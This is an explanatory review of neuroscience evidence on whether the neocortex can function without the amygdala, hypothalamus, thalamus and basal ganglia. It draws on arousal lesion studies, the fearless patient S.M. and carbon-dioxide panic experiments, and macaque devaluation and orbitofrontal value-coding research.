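# Whether the neocortex can work without the amygdala, hypothalamus and other subcortical emotional structures

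## The question, and how deep brain structures reach the neocortex

The neocortex, or cortex, is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Most of it has six layers of cells, and it is central to perception, language and planning. The subcortical structures beneath it keep the brain awake, track what the body needs, help start actions and supply much of the sense that things are good or bad. The cortex and these structures normally operate together. It is less clear how much the cortex can still do when the deeper structures are missing because of disease, surgery or abnormal development, and whether a system with only a cortex could want anything.

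Researchers ask this question to learn what motivation in the brain depends on, and because Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned brain theorist, argued that a machine that copied only the neocortex would have no goals of its own.

### Four senses of "work"

Whether the cortex can work alone depends on which of at least four abilities "work" refers to. The most basic is staying in a waking state. Researchers usually judge this from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the cortex's electrical activity, which shows small, fast waves in waking and large, slow waves in deep sleep. The second is perceiving, remembering and reasoning, such as recognising a face or doing a sum. The third is assigning value, which means registering how good or bad something is, such as food, pain or a friend's arrival. The fourth is starting action unprompted, such as getting up, speaking or taking up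 a line of thought.

One of these abilities can be impaired while others remain, and even the simplest is hard to measure. Low doses of atropine, a drug that blocks the signalling chemical acetylcholine, slow a person's EEG and impair complex mental tasks, yet the person stays awake and can hold a conversation.

Value is even harder to define. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) defines a reward as anything for which an animal will work. That is practical in a laboratory, but an animal that stops working for food may have lost its appetite or its ability to start acting, and the definition alone cannot distinguish the two. A devaluation test helps. The experimenter lets an animal eat its fill of one food, then offers it the chance to work for more. The animal stops straight away if the food's current value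 guides it, but carries on if the action has become a habit.

### The structures beneath the cortex

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that tracks bodily needs and drives hunger, thirst, sex, defence and hormone release. The Swiss physiologist Walter Hess passed electric current through different parts of it in awake cats. Current in some places made a cat calm and sleepy, while current in others made it hungry, thirsty or afraid, or made it attack the nearest object (Šimić, Tkalčić and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding Emotions*). Hunger and pain are innate drives, sources of reward or aversion that an animal does not have to learn from other rewards. Rolls suggests there may be around a hundred built-in rewards and punishers, including novelty and solving an intellectual problem.

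The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei (distinct groups of nerve cells) in each temporal lobe, links events to threat and reward. Its role is broader than its reputation as the brain's fear centre suggests. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards* (Johnson and Grabenhorst, 2025) reviews recordings from monkeys that could save up for a larger reward over several steps. Single amygdala neurons tracked how much the coming reward was worth, how many steps the monkey planned to take and how far along it was.

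The thalamus lies deep in the middle of the brain and passes signals to the cortex. All the senses except smell reach the cortex through it, so without a thalamus the cortex is blind, deaf and unable to feel touch (Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner, 2022, *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*). The basal ganglia are deep nuclei that help to select and start actions and thoughts. Signals enter them mainly through the striatum and leave through the pallidum and part of the substantia nigra, a midbrain region. Nearby midbrain neurons release dopamine, a signalling chemical that animals need for motivated action and that contributes to learning from reward.

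Two parts of the cortex also belong with these emotional structures, which makes it harder to assign feeling to the areas below the cortex and thinking to the cortex. In the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, many neurons signal how valuable an expected outcome is. The insula, a folded-in patch of cortex at the side of the brain, receives signals about the state of the body.

### Arousal: the route that keeps the cortex awake

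In the 1930s the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the midbrain of cats, separating the forebrain from most of the brainstem. Their EEGs then showed large, synchronised waves like those of sleep. When Bremer cut lower down, between the brain and the spinal cord, the cats kept a normal cycle of sleep and waking. Bremer proposed that the brain needs incoming sensation to stay awake.

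Later work pointed to a dedicated system instead. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022) reviews how experimenters narrowed the search to a small region of the upper brainstem, the only place in the nervous system where a single focal lesion causes coma. A cortex cut off from its inputs and left unstimulated drifts into slow waves, so something below it must provide steady input. Waking and sleeping do not require the cortex, however. *A Layered Control Architecture of Sleep and Arousal* notes that dogs, rats, cats and mice still do both after losing it.

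Deep brain structures reach the neocortex through the ascending arousal system. The review *Neuronal Nicotinic Receptors in Sleep-Related Epilepsy* describes two branches. One runs from the brainstem to the thalamus and excites cells there that project to the cortex. The other runs lower, to the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain, which both send fibres widely across the cortex. The basal forebrain is a group of nuclei at the base of the front of the brain.

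Textbooks long gave the thalamic branch the main role in keeping the cortex awake, but the lesion evidence favours the lower branch. Cats that had lost nearly the whole thalamus were awake and moving within one to three days, although a wake-like EEG took ten days to return. In lightly anaesthetised rats, stimulating the brainstem activated the cortex even with the thalamus numbed, but numbing the basal forebrain returned the cortex to sleep-like rhythms. The thalamus therefore matters rather little for keeping the cortex awake, although it matters a great deal for perception.

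Several chemicals carry the arousal signal. Grady and colleagues collected the experiments in which researchers removed or silenced one of them at a time:

| Chemical | Main source | What happens to waking without it |
|---|---|---|
| Noradrenaline | Locus coeruleus, in the brainstem | Mice unable to make it had normal sleep in one study and about two hours less waking a day in another |
| Serotonin | Raphe nuclei, in the brainstem | Mice with almost none were awake more than usual, apparently because they were cold: in a cage at 33 °C their sleep was normal |
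| Histamine | Posterior hypothalamus | Slightly less waking |
| Orexin | Lateral hypothalamus | Narcolepsy, with unstable switching between sleep and waking but a largely normal total of each |
| Acetylcholine | Basal forebrain and two brainstem nuclei | Damage to the brainstem sources reduced waking moderately or not at all |
| Dopamine | Midbrain | Silencing the neurons reduced waking by roughly 30 per cent |

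None of the six cell groups is necessary on its own. Yet in cats, moving a cut just a few millimetres forward changes the result from a normal EEG to coma. Grady and colleagues see two main explanations. Many cell groups may jointly prevent coma, so that only damage to all of them causes it, or one unidentified group may be mainly responsible for preventing it. They stress the evidence for an unidentified group, because the loss is so abrupt and because coma-causing injuries in patients cluster in the same small area.

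### Dopamine, the amygdala and the hypothalamus

Dopamine affects the cortex partly through other structures. It goes mainly to the striatum, where it influences which actions the basal ganglia allow. Dopamine neurons that supply the striatum also send branches down to movement centres in the brainstem, and according to Suryanarayana and colleagues, a burst of dopamine can prime those centres before the striatum's own output takes effect. Dopamine also acts on the cortex more directly. *When does consciousness arise?* lists it among the chemicals that adjust how excitable cortical cells are.

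The amygdala's connections to the cortex are more specific. Its lateral nucleus receives signals from all the senses, especially from the visual areas of the temporal lobe that recognise objects. These signals then pass to the basolateral and basomedial nuclei, which project directly to the prefrontal cortex and the striatum. In monkeys, the prefrontal targets are mainly the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobe (Giarrocco and Averbeck, 2022, *Anatomical organization of forebrain circuits in the primate*). The sensory connections typically run both ways, so the amygdala can also change how strongly visual areas respond to something that matters. A separate output pathway runs through the central and medial nuclei to the hypothalamus and brainstem and produces bodily reactions such as freezing or a racing heart.

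Researchers disagree about how much these upward connections influence the cortex in people. Rolls argues, using estimates from brain scans, that the human amygdala has only weak effective connectivity back to the cortex, meaning that its activity does little to drive activity there. On this view, the amygdala mostly handles bodily responses, while the orbitofrontal cortex represents reward value and felt emotion. Tracing studies in monkeys show that the fibres exist, but this does not outright contradict Rolls, because fibres can exist without having much influence. However, estimates of influence from scans rely on statistical models and are weaker evidence than observing what changes when the amygdala is gone.

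Leopold and Averbeck (2022), in *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain*, sort the paths from the hypothalamus to the cortex into three kinds. One goes to the septum, a part of the basal forebrain that works closely with the hippocampus, and to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which works closely with the amygdala. Another passes through the thalamus, much as sensory signals do, and ends in circuits tied to the amygdala and hippocampus. In the third, hypothalamic cells that make orexin, oxytocin, vasopressin or histamine send fibres directly to the cortex.

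Most of the hypothalamus's influence appears to travel by the indirect paths, at least in rodents. In the rat study *Connections of the juxtaventromedial region of the lateral hypothalamic area*, one small region of the hypothalamus sent very dense fibres to part of the amygdala and only very light ones to the prefrontal cortex. Scans suggest broader direct links in people. *The Cortico-Limbo-Thalamo-Cortical Circuits* describes connections between the hypothalamus and all four lobes of the cortex, based partly on tractography, which reconstructs fibre bundles from the movement of water in brain tissue. But tractography cannot show which way signals run along a bundle, so some of these links may carry signals to the hypothalamus rather than from it.

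### Loops through the basal ganglia, and the routes back down

The basal ganglia are connected to the cortex in loops. An area of frontal cortex projects to its own part of the striatum, which projects to the pallidum and substantia nigra, which project to the thalamus, which projects back to the same area of cortex. Giarrocco and Averbeck describe an orderly layout in monkeys, in which the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex projects to the upper striatum, and the orbitofrontal and ventromedial areas project to the lower part, called the ventral striatum.

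The amygdala projects to the same ventral striatum and the same part of the thalamus as those orbitofrontal and ventromedial areas. Information about value can therefore enter this loop from the cortex or from the amygdala, and losing one source does not necessarily stop the other. But damage inside the loop can leave the cortex with its knowledge and values intact but without the return signal that helps turn them into action.

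Nearly every upward route has a counterpart going down. In marmosets, two areas of medial prefrontal cortex send dense fibres to the hypothalamus, according to *Medial prefrontal cortex (A32 and A25) projections in the common marmoset*. *Functional Architecture of the Human Hypothalamus* cites evidence that the insula also projects there in rodents, and reports from its own scans of people that activity in the hypothalamus rose and fell with activity in the prefrontal, insular and cingulate cortex. The cortex also projects to the dopamine neurons, and Rolls thinks the orbitofrontal cortex probably supplies their information about reward.

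These connections run in both directions, which affects how every case of damage should be interpreted. A person who loses the hypothalamus loses both a source of hunger signals and the means by which the frontal cortex adjusts hormones and heart rate. If behaviour then changes, the cause may be missing input to the cortex or the loss of a route for its output.

### The "reptile brain" and why biologists reject it

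The popular triune brain theory makes the question look easier than it is. The American neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that the human forebrain contains three formations, inherited from reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals. In his account, the innermost formation (the basal ganglia and brainstem) handled movement and basic life functions, the limbic system around it handled emotion, and the neocortex on the outside handled reasoning. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes MacLean describing them as "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time. If he were right, it would be natural to imagine detaching the neocortex and running it alone.

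The evolutionary story is wrong, and neurobiologists discarded it long ago. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* criticizes introductory psychology textbooks for still repeating it. The best evidence against it comes from the lamprey, a jawless fish whose line split from the one leading to mammals about 560 million years ago. Suryanarayana and colleagues found that lampreys already have basal ganglia, a thalamus, a dopamine system and a pallium, the sheet of tissue from which the mammalian cortex develops. The lamprey pallium also receives an orderly map of the visual world through the thalamus, much as the human visual cortex does.

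The idea that the brain has older and newer parts is partly right. The animals that came before the vertebrates probably had a counterpart of the hypothalamus, along with a midbrain and hindbrain, but no pallium. The review *Five Breakthroughs* dates the pallium, basal ganglia and thalamus to the first vertebrates. The hypothalamus is therefore older than anything resembling a cortex, but the basal ganglia, which MacLean assigned to the reptilian brain, are about the same age as the pallium.

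Later changes in the line leading to primates were mostly growth. Giarrocco and Averbeck propose that a small patch of pallium expanded enormously, and that the striatum, pallidum and thalamus expanded with it and kept their connections in the same order. On this evidence, no ancestor of ours had a pallium without a hypothalamus and basal ganglia beneath it.

### The amygdala is partly cortex

The amygdala complicates the question in another way, because its name has come to cover several different structures. The word comes from the Greek for almond, and its anatomical use goes back to Karl Burdach, who in the early nineteenth century described an almond-shaped lump of grey matter in the human temporal lobe. That lump was only the part anatomists now call the basolateral complex. Later researchers added the neighbouring central and medial nuclei and some adjoining olfactory (smell-related)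 cortex.

In *What is the amygdala?*, Swanson and Petrovich (1998) argued that the amygdala is "neither a structural nor a functional unit". Part of their evidence was which neurotransmitters its cells use. Cells that send long fibres out of the cortex use glutamate, which excites other neurons, while cells that send them out of the striatum use GABA, which inhibits other neurons. In the rat, a dense band of GABA-making cells runs unbroken from the striatum through the central and medial nuclei of the amygdala. The rest of the amygdala has only scattered GABA cells, as cortex does. They concluded that the central and medial nuclei are a specialised part of the striatum, and that the rest is olfactory cortex plus an extension of the claustrum, a thin sheet that they treat as the deepest layer of cortex.

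Swanson and Petrovich admitted that the link to the claustrum needed more evidence, and anatomists still argue over the details, but the broad division has held up. *Refocusing neuroscience* reports that the basolateral part comes mostly from the same embryonic tissue as the cortex, and the central and medial part mostly from the tissue that forms the basal ganglia. James, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *The proto-cortical amygdala*, go further and argue that the basolateral complex functions as an early form of neocortex. They also give the best reason for keeping the old name, which is that the same subdivisions, with similar connections, recur across reptiles, birds and mammals. This suggests that the parts work as a unit despite their different origins.

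The amygdala's origins matter more than its name when asking what the cortex can do alone. Anatomists class the amygdala as subcortical by convention, but a disease that destroys all of it removes some tissue that is cortical in everything but position. An intact cortex also still includes the orbitofrontal area and the insula, which deal with value and bodily feeling, so no anatomical boundary cleanly separates "the cortex" from "the emotional structures".

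### What lesions can and cannot show

Most of the evidence comes from lesions, meaning damage to a structure from disease, injury or experiment. If an ability survives the complete loss of a structure, the structure was not necessary for it, at least in that brain at that time. If the ability disappears, either the structure or something lost with it was necessary. Survival is usually the more informative result, provided the damage was complete.

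Stimulating a structure can show that its activity is enough to produce an effect, but not that the structure is necessary for it. For example, stimulating various brain regions, or even nerves in the body, will wake an animal, but this doesn't show that the animal needs those nerves to stay awake.

Lesion evidence is limited because long fibres from elsewhere run through most deep brain structures, and an injury usually damages them along with the cells of interest. Monkeys with large electrical burns in the rear of the hypothalamus became lastingly lethargic, as did patients in the epidemic of encephalitis lethargica, or "sleeping sickness", that began during the First World War. But when researchers used ibotenic acid, a poison that kills cell bodies and spares passing fibres, the sleepiness was only temporary. Part of the original effect therefore probably came from severed fibres. Evidence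 from strokes and infections in people has the same limit, because the damage they cause is much more like that of the burns than that of the poison.

Brains also compensate for damage. Some cats were comatose after their midbrain was cut but regained a waking EEG and a daily rhythm over the following month, so tests in the first week and the fifth would have given opposite results. Compensation may also explain why destroying the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons did not reduce waking, and in some experiments increased it, while briefly silencing those neurons in one part of the region, the ventral tegmental area, reduced waking a great deal. Alternatively, the cruder lesions may have destroyed neighbouring cells with the opposite effect.

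The third limit is that a structure may be needed to build an ability but not to run it afterwards. Leopold and Averbeck argue this for the hypothalamus, which they describe as a tutor to the rest of the forebrain. In their account, a newborn's drives push it to suckle, explore and play, and this experience trains the cortex, which gradually takes over directing behaviour. One of their examples is the patches of primate cortex that specialise in faces. Genes seem to fix where these patches are, but the patches work normally only after the animal has had experience of faces, which an inborn tendency to look at them helps to provide.

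When an adult loses a deep brain structure, that structure may already have trained the cortex. Such a patient can show that a trained cortex works without the structure, but not whether an untrained cortex could have learned the same things. Only cases of damage at or before birth can help answer that question, and compensation complicates these cases the most because the young brain is best able to rewire itself.

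## People and monkeys without an amygdala

The best-studied person without a working amygdala is S.M., a woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited disorder that can destroy the amygdala on both sides of the brain and leave most of the rest intact. The disease took hold in her adolescence, and nothing in the outside world has terrified her since. People with damage to both amygdalae and little else are extremely rare, so neuroscientists base much of what they believe about the human amygdala on her and a few others.

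In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues studied S.M. when she was 44. Her scores on standard tests of intelligence, memory, language and perception were in the normal range and had been stable for two decades. But she was very poor at recognising fear in other people's faces and at fear conditioning, which means learning to fear a harmless signal that comes before something unpleasant. S.M. is awake, reasons normally and starts things of her own accord, so her case is mainly evidence about value.

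She lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, where attackers have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint. She was also nearly killed in an act of domestic violence. Police reports support her account. She remembers feeling upset and angry but not afraid, and Feinstein and colleagues think she keeps getting into such situations partly because she has great difficulty spotting threats and learning to avoid them. In the study *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage*, two experienced clinical psychologists who knew nothing about her condition interviewed her and considered her a resilient survivor.

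S.M. knows what fear is and uses words for it correctly in conversation. This fits with other evidence that the concept doesn't depend much on the amygdala. In *Fear and the Human Amygdala*, Adolphs and colleagues compared people with amygdala damage on one or both sides with people whose brain damage lay elsewhere. Damage to both sides made it harder to recognise or picture a frightened face, but had relatively little effect on what a patient could say about fear.

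### Snakes, a haunted house and films

Feinstein and colleagues tested whether anything could frighten S.M. They first took her to an exotic pet shop, because she had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. She went to the snakes without prompting. She held one for more than three minutes, rubbing its scales and touching its tongue, and never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although a shop employee kept telling her that they might bite. She also reached for a tarantula and had to be stopped. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious.

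S.M. could say that these animals were dangerous and that she disliked them, but whatever her cortex stored about snakes was not enough to make her cautious. She had behaved in much the same way when she came across a large snake outdoors, so this wasn't just because the pet shop felt safe.

The next test was a haunted house, set up for Halloween in a former sanatorium. S.M. walked through it with five women she had never met and led the way from the start. When actors dressed as monsters jumped out, the other women screamed, but S.M. smiled, laughed or tried to talk to the actors. She frightened one actor by poking the monster's head to find out what it felt like. She rated her fear at 0 throughout, but said she was very excited, as she would be on a rollercoaster.

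The researchers then showed her ten frightening film clips, mixed with others chosen to provoke disgust, anger, sadness, happiness or surprise. She laughed at the happy clips, shouted in revulsion at the disgusting ones, and reported strong feelings of the appropriate kind. The frightening clips produced little or no fear, although she enjoyed them and asked for the title of one so that she could rent it. She also said that most people would probably find them scary, so it is unlikely that she simply failed to understand them.

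S.M. carried a small computer for three months. It prompted her three times a day to rate how strongly she felt each of 50 emotions, which produced 156 sets of ratings. She repeatedly reported every basic emotion except fear. She consistently gave the lowest possible rating to six words: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. Feinstein and colleagues conclude that the amygdala's role in emotional experience is specific to fear, but her ratings for guilt and shame suggest that it may be somewhat broader. No healthy people kept the same diary, so it is hard to tell how unusual her lack of guilt and shame was.

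They attribute S.M.'s fearlessness to a lost connection between the parts of her cortex that recognise a snake and the circuits in her hypothalamus and brainstem that produce the bodily changes of fear. Both are intact, but she lacks the amygdala, which normally links them. They also hold that a person has to undergo these bodily changes before feeling afraid, so S.M. feels no fear if the sight of a snake cannot trigger them. They therefore predicted in the same paper that a threat from inside the body might still frighten someone like S.M., because the signal could reach the brainstem without going through the amygdala.

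### Panic without an amygdala

Two years later, Feinstein, the psychiatrist John Wemmie and others tested that prediction with carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. They recruited S.M. and the identical twins A.M. and B.G., who also have Urbach-Wiethe disease. Each woman took one deep breath of gas containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. Psychiatrists often use this procedure to study panic, and any panic it causes lasts about 30 seconds to a minute.

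All three panicked. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), they gasped for air, their heart rates shot up and they tried to tear off their masks. S.M. had been fearless as the researchers prepared her, but within seconds she was crying for help. All three said they had never felt anything like it. The Psychologist's *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala* (2013) reports that they panicked again when the researchers repeated the test, but were untroubled when the mask delivered ordinary air.

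Only three of 12 healthy participants panicked. Those three reported about as much fear as the patients and had similar physical reactions. While waiting for the gas, many of the healthy participants began to sweat and their hearts sped up, but the patients showed no sign of dread, even though they could see the equipment. The broken-connection account predicts this, because dreading the gas means treating something visible as a threat.

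The result surprised Wemmie, who had found in mice that the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide and produces fear. But the patients still had the main carbon dioxide sensor that controls breathing, the retrotrapezoid nucleus in the brainstem. The review *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* estimates that cells in the basolateral amygdala are about ten times less sensitive to the gas than cells in this nucleus, although it cautions that the two can't be compared directly. Feinstein's team proposed that carbon dioxide acts on receptors that signal directly to the brainstem and other sites that produce panic, while frightening sights and sounds mostly reach those sites through the amygdala.

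The researchers suggested that an intact amygdala may normally hold panic back, which would explain why people without one panicked more often than healthy people. The results support this only weakly. Six of the 15 people in the study panicked, including all three patients. If the amygdala made no difference, the chance that all three would be among the six is about 4 per cent. Two of the three were also identical twins, so they may have reacted alike for reasons unrelated to the amygdala.

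A later experiment with the twins weakens the idea further. *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues, 2016) used isoproterenol instead of carbon dioxide, because carbon dioxide acts on the lungs, blood vessels and brain all at once. Isoproterenol resembles adrenaline and acts mainly outside the brain, causing a pounding heart and breathlessness. The twins received 0.1 micrograms, then salt water, then 4 micrograms, without being told which was which. The researchers counted a reaction as a panic attack if at least four symptoms rose by five points or more on a ten-point scale.

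At the highest dose both twins felt more anxious, but only B.G. panicked. Four of 15 healthy women panicked, about the same proportion as with carbon dioxide. B.G. rated her breathlessness at 10 out of 10 and A.M. reported none, even though the drug had raised both twins' heart rates by a normal amount. In a second experiment with a range of doses, neither twin noticed any change in her heartbeat or breathing below 2 micrograms, whereas most healthy women noticed one from 0.5 micrograms upwards. The amygdala may therefore help people to notice changes in their bodies, which would make it part of the route for internal threats after all, though not an essential part.

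The Psychologist raises the question of how people who have never felt panic as adults could recognise it, and suggests that S.M. may simply understand the concept well. Her behaviour is also evidence that she panicked, since she grabbed at the mask and afterwards held on to the experimenter's hand until she had calmed down.

Even one clear case of panic in someone with no amygdala shows that fear does not require the amygdala, but not that the cortex can produce fear by itself. The University of Iowa suggests the panic might have started in the brainstem, the diencephalon (which includes the thalamus and hypothalamus) or the insula. All three patients still had all of these regions, and only the insula is part of the cortex.

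### Mood, disgust and choice

People rarely face haunted houses or suffocation tests, so everyday mood may be a better guide to whether things still feel good or bad. In 2002, the psychologists Adam Anderson and Elizabeth Phelps published a study of how people with amygdala damage rated their own feelings. They compared the positive feelings, negative feelings and anxiety of one patient, S.P., who had lost the amygdala on both sides, with those of healthy people, and concluded that the patients' general mood was intact. The textbook chapter *Chapter 8: Fear, Anxiety, and Stress* suggests that the amygdala may help people identify emotions in others without controlling what they feel themselves.

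That is hard to reconcile with the results from S.M., who scored near the bottom on eight fear questionnaires that she filled in repeatedly over three years. Patients with similar damage can differ a great deal. The twins' scans show matching holes where the amygdala should be, yet one twin could still recognise fear in faces and the other had trouble. Most importantly here, both S.M. and S.P. went on having good and bad feelings without an amygdala.

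Some of that feeling may depend on the cortex. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* (Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers, 2009) describes two patients whose brain damage included the front of the insula. Neither could feel disgust, and both had difficulty recognising it in others. S.M., whose damage is confined to the amygdala, reacted to disgusting films with shouts of revulsion. Bastiaansen and colleagues nevertheless find little evidence that each emotion has its own region, such as the insula for disgust and the amygdala for fear. Their view is supported by the fact that S.M. panicked without a working amygdala.

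*Contributions of the Amygdala to Reward Expectancy and Choice Signals in Human Prefrontal Cortex* reports brain scans of two people with damage to both amygdalae. During the scans, they played a reversal game, in which players learn which of two options pays better and then have to switch when the better option changes. Reward-related activity in the patients' prefrontal cortex was very different from that of healthy players. This suggests that the cortex normally relies on the amygdala to work out what a choice is worth. But the scans track blood flow, an indirect measure of neural activity, and the study had only two patients. In monkeys, researchers can choose exactly what to remove and then record from single cells in the cortex.

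### What the amygdala adds to a monkey's choices

An intact monkey's amygdala has a lot of information about value. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons*, tested whether amygdala neurons combine the size of a reward with its probability in the way that economists expect of a consistent chooser. Suppose a monkey prefers reward A to B, and B to C. The continuity axiom holds that there must be some probability *p* at which the monkey is indifferent between these two options:

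- B for certain
- A with probability *p*, and C with probability 1 − *p*

For example, B might be a medium drink of juice, A a large one and C a few drops. If *p* is high, the monkey gambles, and if it is low, the monkey takes the medium drink. Grabenhorst and colleagues used the choices of two monkeys to find the *p* at which each was indifferent. At that point, amygdala neurons responded about equally to the two options, which suggests that they encoded how much each option was worth to that particular monkey.

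However, recordings like these cannot show that a monkey needs its amygdala to value things, because other cells may carry the same information. The devaluation test does address this. Murray and Rudebeck (2013), in *The drive to strive*, describe a version for macaques, which has several steps:

1. The monkey sees 60 pairs of objects. One object in each pair always has food under it and the other never does. Half of the rewarded objects hide one food, such as peanuts, and half hide another, such as fruit.
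2. The monkey learns by trial and error to pick the rewarded object in every pair.
3. The experimenter now pairs the rewarded objects with each other, so that the monkey chooses between an object that hides peanuts and one that hides fruit. There is no wrong answer. These choices show what the monkey prefers normally.
4. On another day, the monkey eats as many peanuts as it wants before the test. The experimenter then offers the same kind of choice.
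5. The experimenter repeats the test after the monkey has eaten its fill of fruit.

A monkey that has just filled up on peanuts should pick the objects that hide fruit. The difference score measures how far its choices shift in that direction from its normal choices. A score of 20 means that the monkey shifted towards the food it still wanted on 20 of 30 possible trials, or 67 per cent. The objects appear in new combinations on every trial, so the monkey cannot learn the answer during the test and has to work out what the hidden food is worth to it now.

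After a meal, healthy monkeys shift their choices strongly without being trained to. Monkeys without an amygdala choose much as they did before the meal, and this problem lasts a long time. The experimenters destroyed the amygdala with a toxin that spares the nerve fibres passing through it, so severed connections between other regions are an unlikely cause.

Several simpler explanations also fail. The monkeys learned the original pairs at normal speed, so they could see and remember the objects. They still became full, could tell the foods apart and were willing to work for food. When they had not eaten beforehand, their choices matched their preferences. Murray and Rudebeck conclude that these monkeys either fail to connect an object with the new value of its food or cannot use that connection when they choose.

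Removing the orbitofrontal cortex causes the same problem, even though it leaves the amygdala intact. Damage to the hippocampus or the lower outer part of the prefrontal cortex has no effect, according to Murray and Fellows (2021) in *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*. They also describe people with orbitofrontal damage who could easily identify complicated objects but struggled to judge the objects' value.

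One experiment shows that the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex have to work together. The amygdala's fibres to the prefrontal cortex stay on their own side of the brain, so surgeons removed the amygdala on one side and the orbitofrontal cortex on the other, and cut fibres that join the two halves of the forebrain. Each monkey still had one working amygdala and one working orbitofrontal cortex, but the two could no longer communicate directly. These monkeys also had trouble adjusting their choices after a meal.

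The amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex appear to contribute at different moments. An animal has to update the food's value as it eats, and then use the new value when it chooses. The review *Foraging with the frontal cortex* reports that, in lesion experiments, the orbitofrontal cortex is needed for both steps and the amygdala only for updating. If that is right, the cortex can store a current value and act on it once the amygdala has helped to set it. But the review also cites experiments that disrupted only the fibres between the two structures. In these, the amygdala's input to the orbitofrontal cortex was crucial when animals responded to learned signals, so the amygdala may be involved in using values as well.

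### Monkeys that lost the amygdala in infancy

S.M. had an amygdala for at least part of her childhood, and most of the monkeys in these experiments lost theirs as adults, so their cortex could have learned a great deal from the amygdala beforehand. *Effects of Selective Neonatal Amygdala Damage* (Kazama and Bachevalier, 2013) studied five macaques that had lost the amygdala at one to two weeks old, and four others that had a sham operation (surgery without the brain damage).

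The researchers gave both groups the devaluation test at four years old and again at six. The monkeys without an amygdala learned which objects hid food as well as the others did. But after eating their fill of one food, they were much worse than the others at avoiding the objects that hid it.

These monkeys' brains did not make up for the missing amygdala, even with years to reorganise. But the ability to learn that an object leads to food developed normally with almost no contribution from the amygdala at any age. The amygdala therefore seems to be needed throughout life for updating value, but hardly at all for the cortex to learn initially what is rewarding. Because the hypothalamus was intact in these animals, the results do not test Leopold and Averbeck's proposal that it trains the young cortex.

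### Which values depend on the amygdala

Animals without an amygdala can still change their minds about what is good, at least sometimes. In the monkeys' version of the reversal game, the experimenter swaps which of two objects hides food. *Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning in Macaques* describes how monkeys and rodents got better at reversals when experimenters used toxins that damage the amygdala selectively. Researchers had thought for many years that monkeys needed the amygdala for this task, because earlier lesions of it had made them worse.

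Reversal and devaluation both require an animal to abandon a choice that used to be good. In a reversal, the food has moved, and the monkey can discover this by looking under the object. In devaluation, the food is in the same place, but the monkey's body has changed. This suggests that a monkey without an amygdala can keep up with changes in where rewards are but has trouble with changes in how much it wants them.

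Another experiment tested learned values separately from values that are probably innate. Kaskan, Nicholas and colleagues (2022), in *Attention to Stimuli of Learned versus Innate Biological Value Relies on Separate Neural Systems*, compared three macaques that had lost all or nearly all of the amygdala with three healthy ones. A picture appeared in the middle of a screen and a small target appeared to one side at the same time. The monkey earned water by looking from the picture to the target, and this eye movement started later if the picture held the monkey's attention.

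Kaskan and colleagues showed monkeys some pictures that had recently led to water 75 per cent of the time and others that had led to it only 25 per cent of the time. Monkeys with and without an amygdala were both slower to look away from the 75 per cent pictures, although the researchers had expected these pictures to distract monkeys without an amygdala less. The groups differed when the pictures showed snakes, spiders, crocodiles or other monkeys, which macaques find interesting without training. These pictures held the attention of monkeys without an amygdala much less than that of healthy monkeys.

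The experiment had only three monkeys in each group, so it could easily have missed a small effect on learned rewards. Two of the three operated monkeys also had accidental damage to nearby cortex on one side. The finding about predators does not obviously fit S.M., who could hardly keep away from the snakes in the pet shop. But the measures are very different, since an eye movement takes a fraction of a second and S.M. had several minutes to become curious. Possibly the amygdala helps to catch attention quickly and other structures keep it there.

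If the result holds up, it is evidence against the idea that the amygdala is the brain's general source of value. Monkeys without an amygdala still care about pictures that have been followed by water, but they lose some of their interest in things that matter to macaques from birth.

### Value signals in the cortex after the amygdala has gone

This behavioural evidence does not show what happens in the cortex itself. Rudebeck, Mitz and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of amygdala lesions on reward-value coding in orbital and medial prefrontal cortex*, recorded from single neurons as monkeys chose between two images that led to different amounts of reward, before and after destroying the amygdala. They recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex and in the medial frontal cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe), both of which receive fibres from the amygdala.

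Before the lesions, a larger proportion of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex than in the medial frontal cortex encoded the amount of reward, and they did so sooner after the images appeared. After the lesions, both differences disappeared, mainly because fewer orbitofrontal neurons encoded value. Value signals just before and just after the monkey received its reward also weakened in the orbitofrontal cortex, but not in the medial frontal cortex.

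Many orbitofrontal neurons, however, still encoded how much the images, choices and rewards were worth. Rudebeck and colleagues conclude that these signals depend in large part on sources other than the amygdala. This is some of the most direct evidence available on what the cortex can do without the amygdala. It also fits the behaviour, since an orbitofrontal cortex with weaker value signals could support ordinary preferences and still fail when a preference has to change quickly.

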